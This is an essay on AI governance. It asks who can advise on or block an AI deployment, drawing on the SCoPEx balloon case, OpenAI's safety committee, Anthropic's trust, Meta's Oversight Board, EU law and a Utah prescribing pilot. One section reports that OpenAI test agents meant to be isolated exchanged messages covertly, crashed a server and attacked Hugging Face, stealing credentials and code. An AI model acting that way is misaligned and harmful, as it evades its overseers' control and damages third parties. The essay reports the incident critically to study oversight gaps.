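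An experiment on the atmosphere has no human subjects for a review board to protect. Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard University wanted to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a balloon would release about a kilogram of particles in the stratosphere and measure how they spread, according to the Salata Institute's *Frank Keutsch’s case for cautious curiosity on climate intervention* (2025).

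Shaw and Stock recount in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. The committee could only advise, but the Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind SCoPEx, said publicly that it would not make even the first flight without the committee's formal recommendation.

That flight was to take off in June 2021 from the Swedish Space Corporation's launch site near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. It would test the balloon's steering, power and communications, and would carry no particles. The researchers asked the committee to decide by 15 February.

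The Saami Council represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia. It learned of the flight that February from campaigners against geoengineering and not from Harvard, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). On 24 February the council and three Swedish environmental groups asked the committee and the Swedish Space Corporation to cancel it. Their letter, Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), made four main arguments:

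- The flight's purpose was to make a later release of particles possible, so the committee should not treat it as a harmless equipment test.
- Nobody had consulted the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers.
- Harvard had appointed the committee, and nearly all its members were US citizens or residents.
- The technology could affect the whole world, so nobody should develop it without a global consensus.

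At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. In a statement quoted by The Harvard Crimson, the company said it had done so after talks with experts, stakeholders and the advisory committee, and "in agreement with Harvard". The committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public engagement there, including with Indigenous people. The researchers said they fully supported this.

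The engagement never took place. In June the Saami Council and more than 30 other Indigenous organisations called on Harvard to end the project. According to The Harvard Crimson, Keith said the team was considering moving the test to the United States, but the test never took place there either. In August 2023 the researchers told the committee they had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch gave up the experiment.

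The objections stopped the Swedish flight, but they may not have ended the project three years later. Keutsch told a reporter that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American, and Keith had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023. However, Keutsch also mentioned lessons about governance and engagement, and three years without a flight would have given any team a reason to move on.

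### Why objectors without a veto prevailed

The Saami Council had no enforceable veto, but two of the bodies it wrote to could stop the flight. The researchers had promised to wait for the advisory committee's approval, and the Swedish Space Corporation ran the launch site. As a state-owned company, the corporation also had to consider the ministers who received copies of the letter.

Reputation helps explain why neither body let the flight go ahead. The researchers had presented SCoPEx as an example of good governance, which would have been hard to believe if they had gone ahead despite objections from people they had never consulted. Publicity increased the reputational risk, but the best-known opponents, including Greta Thunberg and Naomi Klein, cannot account for the cancellation because they joined a public webinar in June, after it had happened.

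Stopping was also easy because no customers or revenue depended on the flight, and the researchers could test a balloon another year. Supporters of the research might answer that any delay matters if the world eventually needs to cool itself quickly, but that harm would fall on people decades from now, who could not complain to Harvard.

Because all these conditions were present, we can't tell from this case alone which ones mattered. Comparison with other cases suggests that what would be lost by stopping matters more than publicity. The British women's pension campaign was well publicized, but the government refused to pay compensation, which would have cost at least £3.5 billion. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, and the controversy damaged trust in the agency. A company stood to lose sales if the drug was rejected,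 and patients had few other treatments.

Whether stopping the flight was right is a separate question. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that the experiment posed negligible environmental risk. That is a good reply to concerns about the balloon, but most of the letter was about where the research might lead. People living in 2080 might want protection from a dangerous technology, or they might want to know whether it works.

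Consulting the Saami Council earlier might have helped. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment near Australia's Great Barrier Reef, which went ahead with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation and with an observer taking part. But the Saami Council's vice president described the council's opposition to solar geoengineering as instinctive and categorical, so it might have refused even if Harvard had asked first.

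Talati, a former co-chair of the committee, points out that it was created only after the researchers had spent a few years designing SCoPEx for a flight in the United States. She thinks that governance can work for small experiments, and that others can build on the committee's rules for legal, financial, scientific and public review.

### When advice can stop a project

SCoPEx suggests six conditions under which advice can work like a veto. An outsider could check each of them at an AI company.

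| Condition | In the SCoPEx case | What to check at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker has promised to wait for approval | The researchers would not fly without the committee's recommendation | Whether the promise is public, and who can change it |
| The project needs a partner that can refuse | The Swedish Space Corporation ran the launch site | Whether a supplier or major customer could halt the launch |
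| Outsiders learn of the plan in time | Campaigners knew about four months before the flight | Whether the company gives notice before it deploys |
| Ignoring the advice would damage a valued reputation | Harvard's researchers had promised good governance | Whether staff, customers or investors would object strongly |
| Stopping costs little | No product or sales depended on the flight | How much revenue and investment depend on the launch |
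| Waiting costs little | The test could take place another year | Whether a rival is about to release something similar |

A promise or an indispensable partner gives somebody the power to stop the project, and the other conditions make them more willing to use it. One case cannot show that all six conditions are necessary. A company with a lot of money at stake might still keep a promise if breaking it would cost even more.

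Early notice may be the easiest condition to lose. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), by a former committee chair, quotes a lead investigator as saying "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this reaction when people expect a well-informed superior to overrule them. The former chair wants common rules for all such research, so that a team cannot escape objections by keeping its plans quiet.

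## Who can now advise on or block an AI deployment

An AI company usually needs no outsider's permission to release a model, unlike Harvard's researchers, who needed somebody else's launch site and had promised to wait for their committee. The release goes ahead unless a body inside the company, a regulator or an important customer stops it. Most of the people the model will affect have no place in any of these.

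Non-users are the largest group of absent parties. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software never accepted its terms of service and cannot cancel a subscription in protest. Children use chatbots under rules that adults write. People abroad live with models governed mainly by the law of the developer's country. Future people inherit the results of decisions that nobody can reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, the numbers that make a model work, it cannot recall the copies.

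Mushkani, Berard and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that everyone affected by AI has a right to help govern it. They use a scale that the planner Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to rank public participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They find that AI developers seldom do more than inform or consult their users, and often do not inform or consult non-users at all.

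### Whether AI systems are absent parties too

Some people would add the AI systems themselves to the list. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases and still lets users get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake.

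Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has two objections. He thinks AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, in which case there is nobody to represent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. The second objection could hold even if the first were wrong, but it concerns what developers teach their models, and a rule for users need not teach a model anything.

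Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). A company might, for example, blame its model for a decision its managers made. This is a good reason not to make a model a legal person, but a weaker reason to ignore any interests it may have. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee considers crabs' interests without making them legal persons.

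Anthropic's rule restricts users but appoints no one to speak for its models, and Anthropic still decides how to train them and when to retire them. Unlike a crab, a model can talk, but its developer has trained it in how to talk about itself, so its testimony is hard to treat as independent. Anyone who wanted to represent AI systems would first have to settle whether they have interests, and there is no agreement on that.

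### A committee that can halt OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can demand changes to a model or veto its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its members may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

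The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, reads its remit broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) published. On his reading, the remit could cover both a chatbot that damages people's mental health and one that helps somebody build a weapon. But OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", and a model that worked badly in Māori or put many people out of work might fall outside it.

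The agreement names nobody who can override the committee, but the nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority if it notifies California's attorney general first. That matters because the company's board has nearly the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, reports that in September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He will be a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second independent director the attorneys general had asked for.

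Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence of how the committee uses its power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, as quoted in Not For Private Gain. He added that requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter has an interest in presenting the committee as effective, and neither the dates of the delays nor the reasons for them are public. Still, two formal delays and a larger number of informal ones are roughly what we would expect from a working veto under the agenda-setter model.

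OpenAI also holds models back itself. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). When the company withdraws a model itself, its committee has nothing to veto. The managers may have expected the committee to refuse the release, or they may have decided against it without considering the committee.

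### The break-in that came before any release

The most serious harm to an outsider so far came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Not For Private Gain gives the sequence:

1. By 12 May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board.
2. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
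3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code.
5. A week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

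A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, since nobody was releasing anything. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have stepped in if somebody had told it what was happening. OpenAI has not said whether anybody did, but it has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

The campaigners found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has formal authority over a company whose employees know far more than it does. Christiano's appointment adds expertise, but one more part-time member cannot read the logs of 1,200 agents. A small permanent staff with direct access to incident reports would probably help the committee more than any new legal powers.

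### A state official who represents all of humanity

The committee must serve humanity as a whole rather than a particular group. Children, for example, might want a slower release and small businesses a faster one, and the committee would have to judge between them. In the agreement, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", but nobody on the committee has the job of arguing for teenagers.

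The nearest thing to an official proxy is Delaware's attorney general, who legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. Only Delaware's residents can vote her out, and they are roughly one in 8,000 of the people she represents on this account.

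The attorneys general of Delaware and California won substantial concessions in the negotiation, including the safety committee's veto. Their continuing powers are mostly over the company's structure. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, but neither attorney general gets a say before OpenAI releases a model. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could take it to court in San Francisco. California's attorney general is therefore a proxy with standing to enforce OpenAI's governance rules, but has little control over the decisions made under them.

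### A trust that chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power over a release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they could elect was to rise from one of five to two and then three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks.

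If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected and hope the new ones would act. This power is strong over several years but clumsy for stopping a launch that is days away. In the invented county, it would be like letting the children's advocate choose most of the county board but not object to the screening system.

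The trust's independence also has limits. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it must file to sell shares to the public, has made the arrangement clearer. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the proposed structure the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share, while the trust would elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for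 good governance, not AI safety.

The trustees are supposed to balance the public's interests with the stockholders'. This makes them less like proxies than OpenAI's committee, whose members are not allowed to consider stockholders' interests on safety questions. Rose's definition would exclude both, since neither body is a public office.

### Advice that Axon ignored

In 2018 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of experts in subjects such as policing, law and civil liberties. Axon could ignore their advice, and it had not appointed them to speak for the people whom police film or stun.

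The board did well at first. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In spring 2022 it voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project after a weekend of public criticism, and nine of the board's 12 members then resigned.

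Resigning is the only sanction an adviser always has, and the resignations from Axon's advisory board drew worldwide attention. But an adviser can resign only once, and the resignations left Axon without the people most likely to object next time. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Until then, Axon had followed the board's advice against facial recognition for about six years, including three after most members had resigned.

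### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

Meta's Oversight Board has both a binding power and an advisory one. Its members review Meta's decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave them up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. When the board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to respond publicly, normally within 60 days.

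The Oversight Board reports that Meta has consistently carried out its rulings on posts, though restoring one post requires almost nothing of Meta. In December 2025 the board said Meta had carried out 75 per cent of its more than 300 policy recommendations. That gap is smaller than one might expect, given that the rulings are binding and the recommendations are not. But the 75 per cent figure needs the same caution as an ombudsman's compliance rate, and Meta has answered some recommendations by saying that it already did what the board wanted.

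A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the orders and the recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which the country's leader, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts.

Meta also decides what to bring to the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its hateful conduct rules worldwide without consulting the board. In April the board criticised the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights. The changes probably affected more people than all the posts the board has ever ruled on. Later that year Meta did ask the board for advice on extending Community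 Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, to other countries.

| Body | Power over a single decision | Whose interests it must serve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release on safety or security grounds | Humanity's, as the company's mission defines them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects and removes directors | The public's, balanced with stockholders' |
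| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–22 | Advice | No particular group's |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding ruling on a post, advice on policy | No particular group's; it applies Meta's stated values and human rights standards |

None of the four has the job of speaking for non-users, children, people abroad or people not yet born. OpenAI's committee comes closest, because its mission is to serve humanity, which includes all of these people.

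### What European authorities can stop

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems. They must list the groups likely to be affected, the harms those groups might suffer, and what staff would do if something went wrong. They must then send the results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices such products.

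Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the agency writes the assessment itself and does not have to wait for approval. The Act encourages but does not require it to involve the affected groups. In these respects, Article 27 resembles the American law on environmental impact statements. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including Article 27, from August 2026 to December 2027.

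The regulators have stronger powers. A market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, sometimes even one that complies with the Act. Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority, whether or not they use the system. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict or recall general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make. These powers mostly apply once a product is on the market, so they amount to a power of recall rather than a right to refuse permission.

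The Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documents it requires companies to keep on high-risk systems and, if those are not enough, ask the regulator to test the system. Each country chooses its own bodies, and Ireland's list includes its Ombudsman for Children. An official proxy for children will therefore have a right to see how a high-risk system works, which is what the advocate in the county case would need most. The ombudsman still won't be able to stop the system without persuading the regulator.

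### What American authorities could stop

American law gives no agency a general power to block a model before its release. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine. This gives a developer a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing so in May 2026. The framework OpenAI published that month for SB 53 and the EU rules largely leaves out models the company uses only internally, although its older framework covers them.

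Two proposals in Congress would go further, to very different degrees. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. A draft that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

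The word "imminent" would leave the unborn with little protection, because a harm that builds up over thirty years is not imminent. The children in the county case would get none, because wrongly sending investigators to several thousand homes is not "catastrophic." The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows less about the model than its developer does. There is a case for a high threshold, because a court order against a useful model harms people too, and if the power were easy to use, officials might abuse it to silence a company they disliked.

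### A supplier that refused its customer

In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic was acting a little like a proxy for the people such uses would harm, since they were not party to the contract. Nobody had asked it to. Its surveillance condition covered only Americans, so it would not have helped foreigners monitored with the same software, but its weapons condition would have protected people abroad as well.

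Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

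This makes it hard to rely on suppliers to protect third parties. A supplier that keeps no control over its model cannot enforce conditions on how customers use it, but one that keeps control may look like a threat to the customer. The Swedish Space Corporation could stop a balloon because Harvard had no quick alternative and no way to punish it, whereas the Pentagon had both a quick alternative and a way to punish its supplier. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

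### The case for a veto

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that only a veto will do. They are concerned with AI research that ends up in weapons and surveillance. Universities, companies and funders already produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but none of these gives anyone the authority to say no. They see three reasons why ethics without a veto fails:

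- Responsibility is spread along a chain of researchers, universities, funders and contractors, so that each can blame another.
- An institution that turns down military money loses it to a rival with fewer scruples.
- A careful ethics review makes people feel that they have dealt with a problem, even if it changes nothing.

One proposal is a committee that can block the transfer or deployment of research if it meets narrow criteria fixed in advance, such as use in weapons that lack meaningful human control. In one sample charter, a university committee has three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five of the eight votes, the committee has 30 days to decide, and a researcher can appeal.

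The diagnosis is persuasive, and the Axon and Meta cases offer some support for it. The charter fits less well with the paper's requirement that affected communities "directly hold veto authority". The two community representatives needed at least three of the other six members to block anything, and those six could issue a veto without them.

### A model that assumes its answer

Sahoo and colleagues support the argument with a small mathematical model. In it, each project has one score for how far somebody can enforce responsibility and another for how much restraint the institutions show. With a full ethics review, the share of harm prevented is the product of the two scores.

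Without a veto, enforceability falls as the chain of institutions gets longer. For n institutions it is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 0.13 for the paper's default of six. Restraint depends on competition, because each institution weighs the prestige of behaving well against the cost of restraint and the money it could take from more scrupulous rivals. With the paper's default values, restraint settles at 0.3/(2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or 0.15, where no institution wants to change course. Multiplying enforceability by restraint gives the share of harm that ethics review alone prevents, which is about 2 per cent.

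The veto's effect on each score is an assumption of the model. Enforceability is set to 1, and restraint is set to the level the veto is meant to impose, such as 0.9. The table shows how much of the result comes from each assumption.

| Assumption | Enforceability | Restraint | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2% |
| The veto improves restraint only | 0.13 | 0.9 | 12% |
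| The veto improves enforceability only | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| The veto works perfectly, as the paper assumes | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Enforcement succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |

In the fourth row, the harm prevented equals the level of restraint we chose as an input. The model therefore describes what a perfectly enforced veto would achieve, but it is not evidence that a real one would come close. The consent law in the Philippines was also a veto on paper, and its enforceability was far below 1. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a toy model and ask for research on real vetoes.

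### Rivals, delay, capture and mandate

The formula for restraint gives a reason against vetoes that bind only some companies. In the formula, the more an institution's rivals hold back, the more money it can make by not holding back. With the default values, an unbound institution abandons restraint altogether once its competitors' average restraint passes 0.375. If a veto held half of an industry at 0.9, the other half's restraint would drop from 0.15 to zero.

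Average restraint would still triple, from 0.15 to 0.45. Whether that helps depends on the harm. If each company's product does separate damage, as with chatbots that mislead teenagers, restraining half of the companies prevents a good part of it. If a customer needs only one willing supplier, as the Pentagon does, restraining half may prevent almost nothing. A company's internal veto is therefore more useful against the first kind of harm, while the second kind needs a rule that covers every supplier.

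Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider a modest delay in research that lasts for years. The same delay is more significant for a company that releases a new model every few months. Vetoes can take years, as in Australia's Northern Territory. Kolter's account is more encouraging, since OpenAI kept releasing models while its committee was asking for delays.

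A veto is open to capture: the people it should restrain may gain control of it, or a government may use it to suppress research it dislikes. Sahoo and colleagues accept that this could happen, and rely on narrow criteria, mixed membership, appeals and publicity to limit it. They add that the alternative is no governance at all, which overlooks recalls, courts, and duties to answer. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) treats AI systems as governors, not absent parties, but it draws a useful lesson from how courts supervise expert agencies. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency chose correctly can still check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. OpenAI's committee publishes no reasons for its delays, so nobody outside can make that check.

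Nearly everyone in this dispute is open to the objection that they lack a mandate. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that research communities could elect the members of a veto body, but researchers are not the people the weapons would hit. OpenAI's directors appoint its committee. In the Pentagon dispute, the government Americans had elected had a better claim to a mandate than Anthropic, which nobody had elected. That claim is strong when the government proposes to watch its own voters, who can remove it. It is much weaker when the government might use an autonomous weapon against people abroad, whom neither it nor the company had asked.

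## Choosing the proxy's power for a given AI deployment

No single power suits every AI deployment. For example, a county can switch off a screening system in an afternoon, but a company can't retrieve a model once thousands of people have copied it. We inferred the five questions below from what happened in other fields. No law or study sets them out as a test, and nobody has tried them.

### Five questions

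1. Can anyone undo the deployment? Suppose a harmful system does its damage evenly over five years and the operator notices after six months. Switching it off then prevents 90 per cent of the harm. If nobody can switch it off, an objection is useful only before launch.
2. How grave is the worst harm? The graver it is, the weaker the suspicion that should be enough to stop a deployment, as the error-cost calculation showed.
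3. Can the proxy see what is happening? A proxy who cannot read the files cannot use a veto sensibly, and may not know that there is anything to veto.
4. How often is the proxy likely to be right? Like relatives guessing a patient's wishes, it will do much better when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Binding powers should therefore cover harms that almost nobody would accept. On disputed matters, advice is safer.
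5. Will delay produce evidence? A pause helps if somebody will use it to run a test whose result could change the decision.

A proxy needs to see the facts before any other power is much use. The proxy should be able to veto a deployment before launch if it could cause grave harm that nobody can undo, but only delay it if it is reversible and somebody can test it. If the proxy is often wrong, the proxy's decisions should be easier to override.

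The gravest harms from AI may seem to call for the strongest proxy power, but most of them have never happened, so nobody has a record of how well proxies predict them. The strongest power may then go to the proxy whose judgment we know least about. Making the power narrow and temporary reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Utah's expiring veto

Utah is trying out a veto that ends when there is enough evidence. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its AI would issue first prescriptions for acne there, after scanning the patient's face and asking about their medical history. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

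1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician reviews 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

The AI can move to each new stage only if it has reached 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, there have been no serious adverse events, and the state has approved in writing. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot runs for twelve months and the company cannot change the safety protocol without the state's signature. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so spot checks would cover at most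 about 40 of the 52 weeks.

If the state does nothing, the physicians keep their veto. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, has the opposite default. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that a state would have 90 days to decide on a company's application to provide care through AI, and that the company would automatically get a provisional licence if the state missed the deadline. An overworked regulator would therefore delay the company in Utah but allow it to proceed under the model bill. The first stage can last a long time, as it has in an earlier Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that the state signed that agreement in January and that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

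The targets are hard to justify. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and told Tanner's magazine, "We don't know the answer to these questions." Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may also agree with it too readily. Even if one patient in 170 suffered serious harm, a group of 500 patients would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including no such case.

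Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the Doctronic pilot partly because human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Utah officials seem to share some of this concern. Their draft law, posted on 24 November, would not count sample checks, or checks made after the output reaches the patient, as "meaningful review" (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The draft would still let systems without such review operate under a temporary state agreement like Nolla's.

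One partial remedy is to let the proxy regain the veto. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a clinical AI's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. The proxy should probably regain the veto when a new version of the model is introduced, because the results from the first 500 patients came from the old version.

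The pilot leaves out most of what makes absent parties hard to protect. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, explains that it accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and sends severe or complex cases to a doctor. The patients have agreed to take part, can see the results themselves and can message a physician. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about children, people who never use the product, or harms that take decades to appear. The physicians judge individual prescriptions but not whether an AI should prescribe at all. Patients can also stop using a cream, so the pilot is a poor guide to irreversible deployments.

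### Powers for three AI deployments

The table applies the five questions to the invented county's screening system, the publication of a model's weights, and a model that only its developer uses.

| | Screening system | Published weights | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Delaying veto | Veto before release | Duty to answer, plus a short emergency pause |
| Trigger | A written objection that names a harm and a way to test for it | The developer cannot rule out a grave harm on a list fixed in advance | A jump in capability, wider access to computer systems, or a serious incident |
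| Time limit | 90 days from when the advocate receives the files | Six months, renewable only on new evidence | 14 days for the pause |
| Override | Two-thirds of the county board, in open session | A public body with no stake in the release, using published criteria | Independent directors may end the pause early; a regulator may extend it |
| Right to information | Variables, error rates by group and caseworkers' discussions | Test results and the model itself, including copies without safeguards | A register of models in use, incident logs and confidential access to staff |

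The periods are rough guesses at how long the work would take. Setting them in advance probably matters more than getting them exactly right. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives worried about government control of AI access wanted rules rather than ad hoc decisions.

### Delaying the screening system

The county can return to sorting reports by hand, as long as it has kept the staff who know how. It can also test the advocate's objection by having the agency score last year's reports twice, once counting investigations that found nothing and once ignoring them, to see which families move up or down the list.

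But old records show neglect mainly where investigators looked, so a family that nobody visited appears safe. The agency should also run the system on new reports for a few weeks without showing staff the scores, and have reviewers examine some of the families that the system and the staff ranked differently. If the agency still wants to deploy the system unchanged, it should publish the results and its reasons. The advocate could order another pause after launch if error rates passed a limit the county had set beforehand.

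The strongest objection is that the delay harms children. At 300 reports a week, staff would sort almost 3,900 reports by hand in 90 days. If the system would have caught one serious case in every 1,000 reports that staff would overlook, the pause would leave about four children in danger, and the advocate represents them too. This objection is decisive if nobody runs the test during the pause. It is weaker if the agency does run it, because the agency could end the pause by finishing early and the board could override the pause in an emergency.

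The 90-day limit carries a real risk, because the agency can wait and then deploy anyway, and a wrongly removed child may suffer for years. But a final veto would also block a system that had done better than the staff in the test, and the county can still switch off a bad one.

### Stopping the publication of weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can release the model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot limit who uses which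 capability, and users can train the safeguards away.

The proxy needs to be able to veto a model before the developer publishes it. The veto should cover only a short list of harms, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. The proxy can safely assume that people in other countries and future decades would not want a model to give such help, but it will need experts to tell it whether a particular model does. The developer should have to show that the risk is acceptably low, because it knows the model best and chooses when to publish.

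If the proxy misses its deadline, its silence should count as neither consent nor refusal, and the decision should pass to the body that can override the proxy. That body should apply the same criteria to every request, which the committee that exempted Gulf drilling from the wildlife law did not do.

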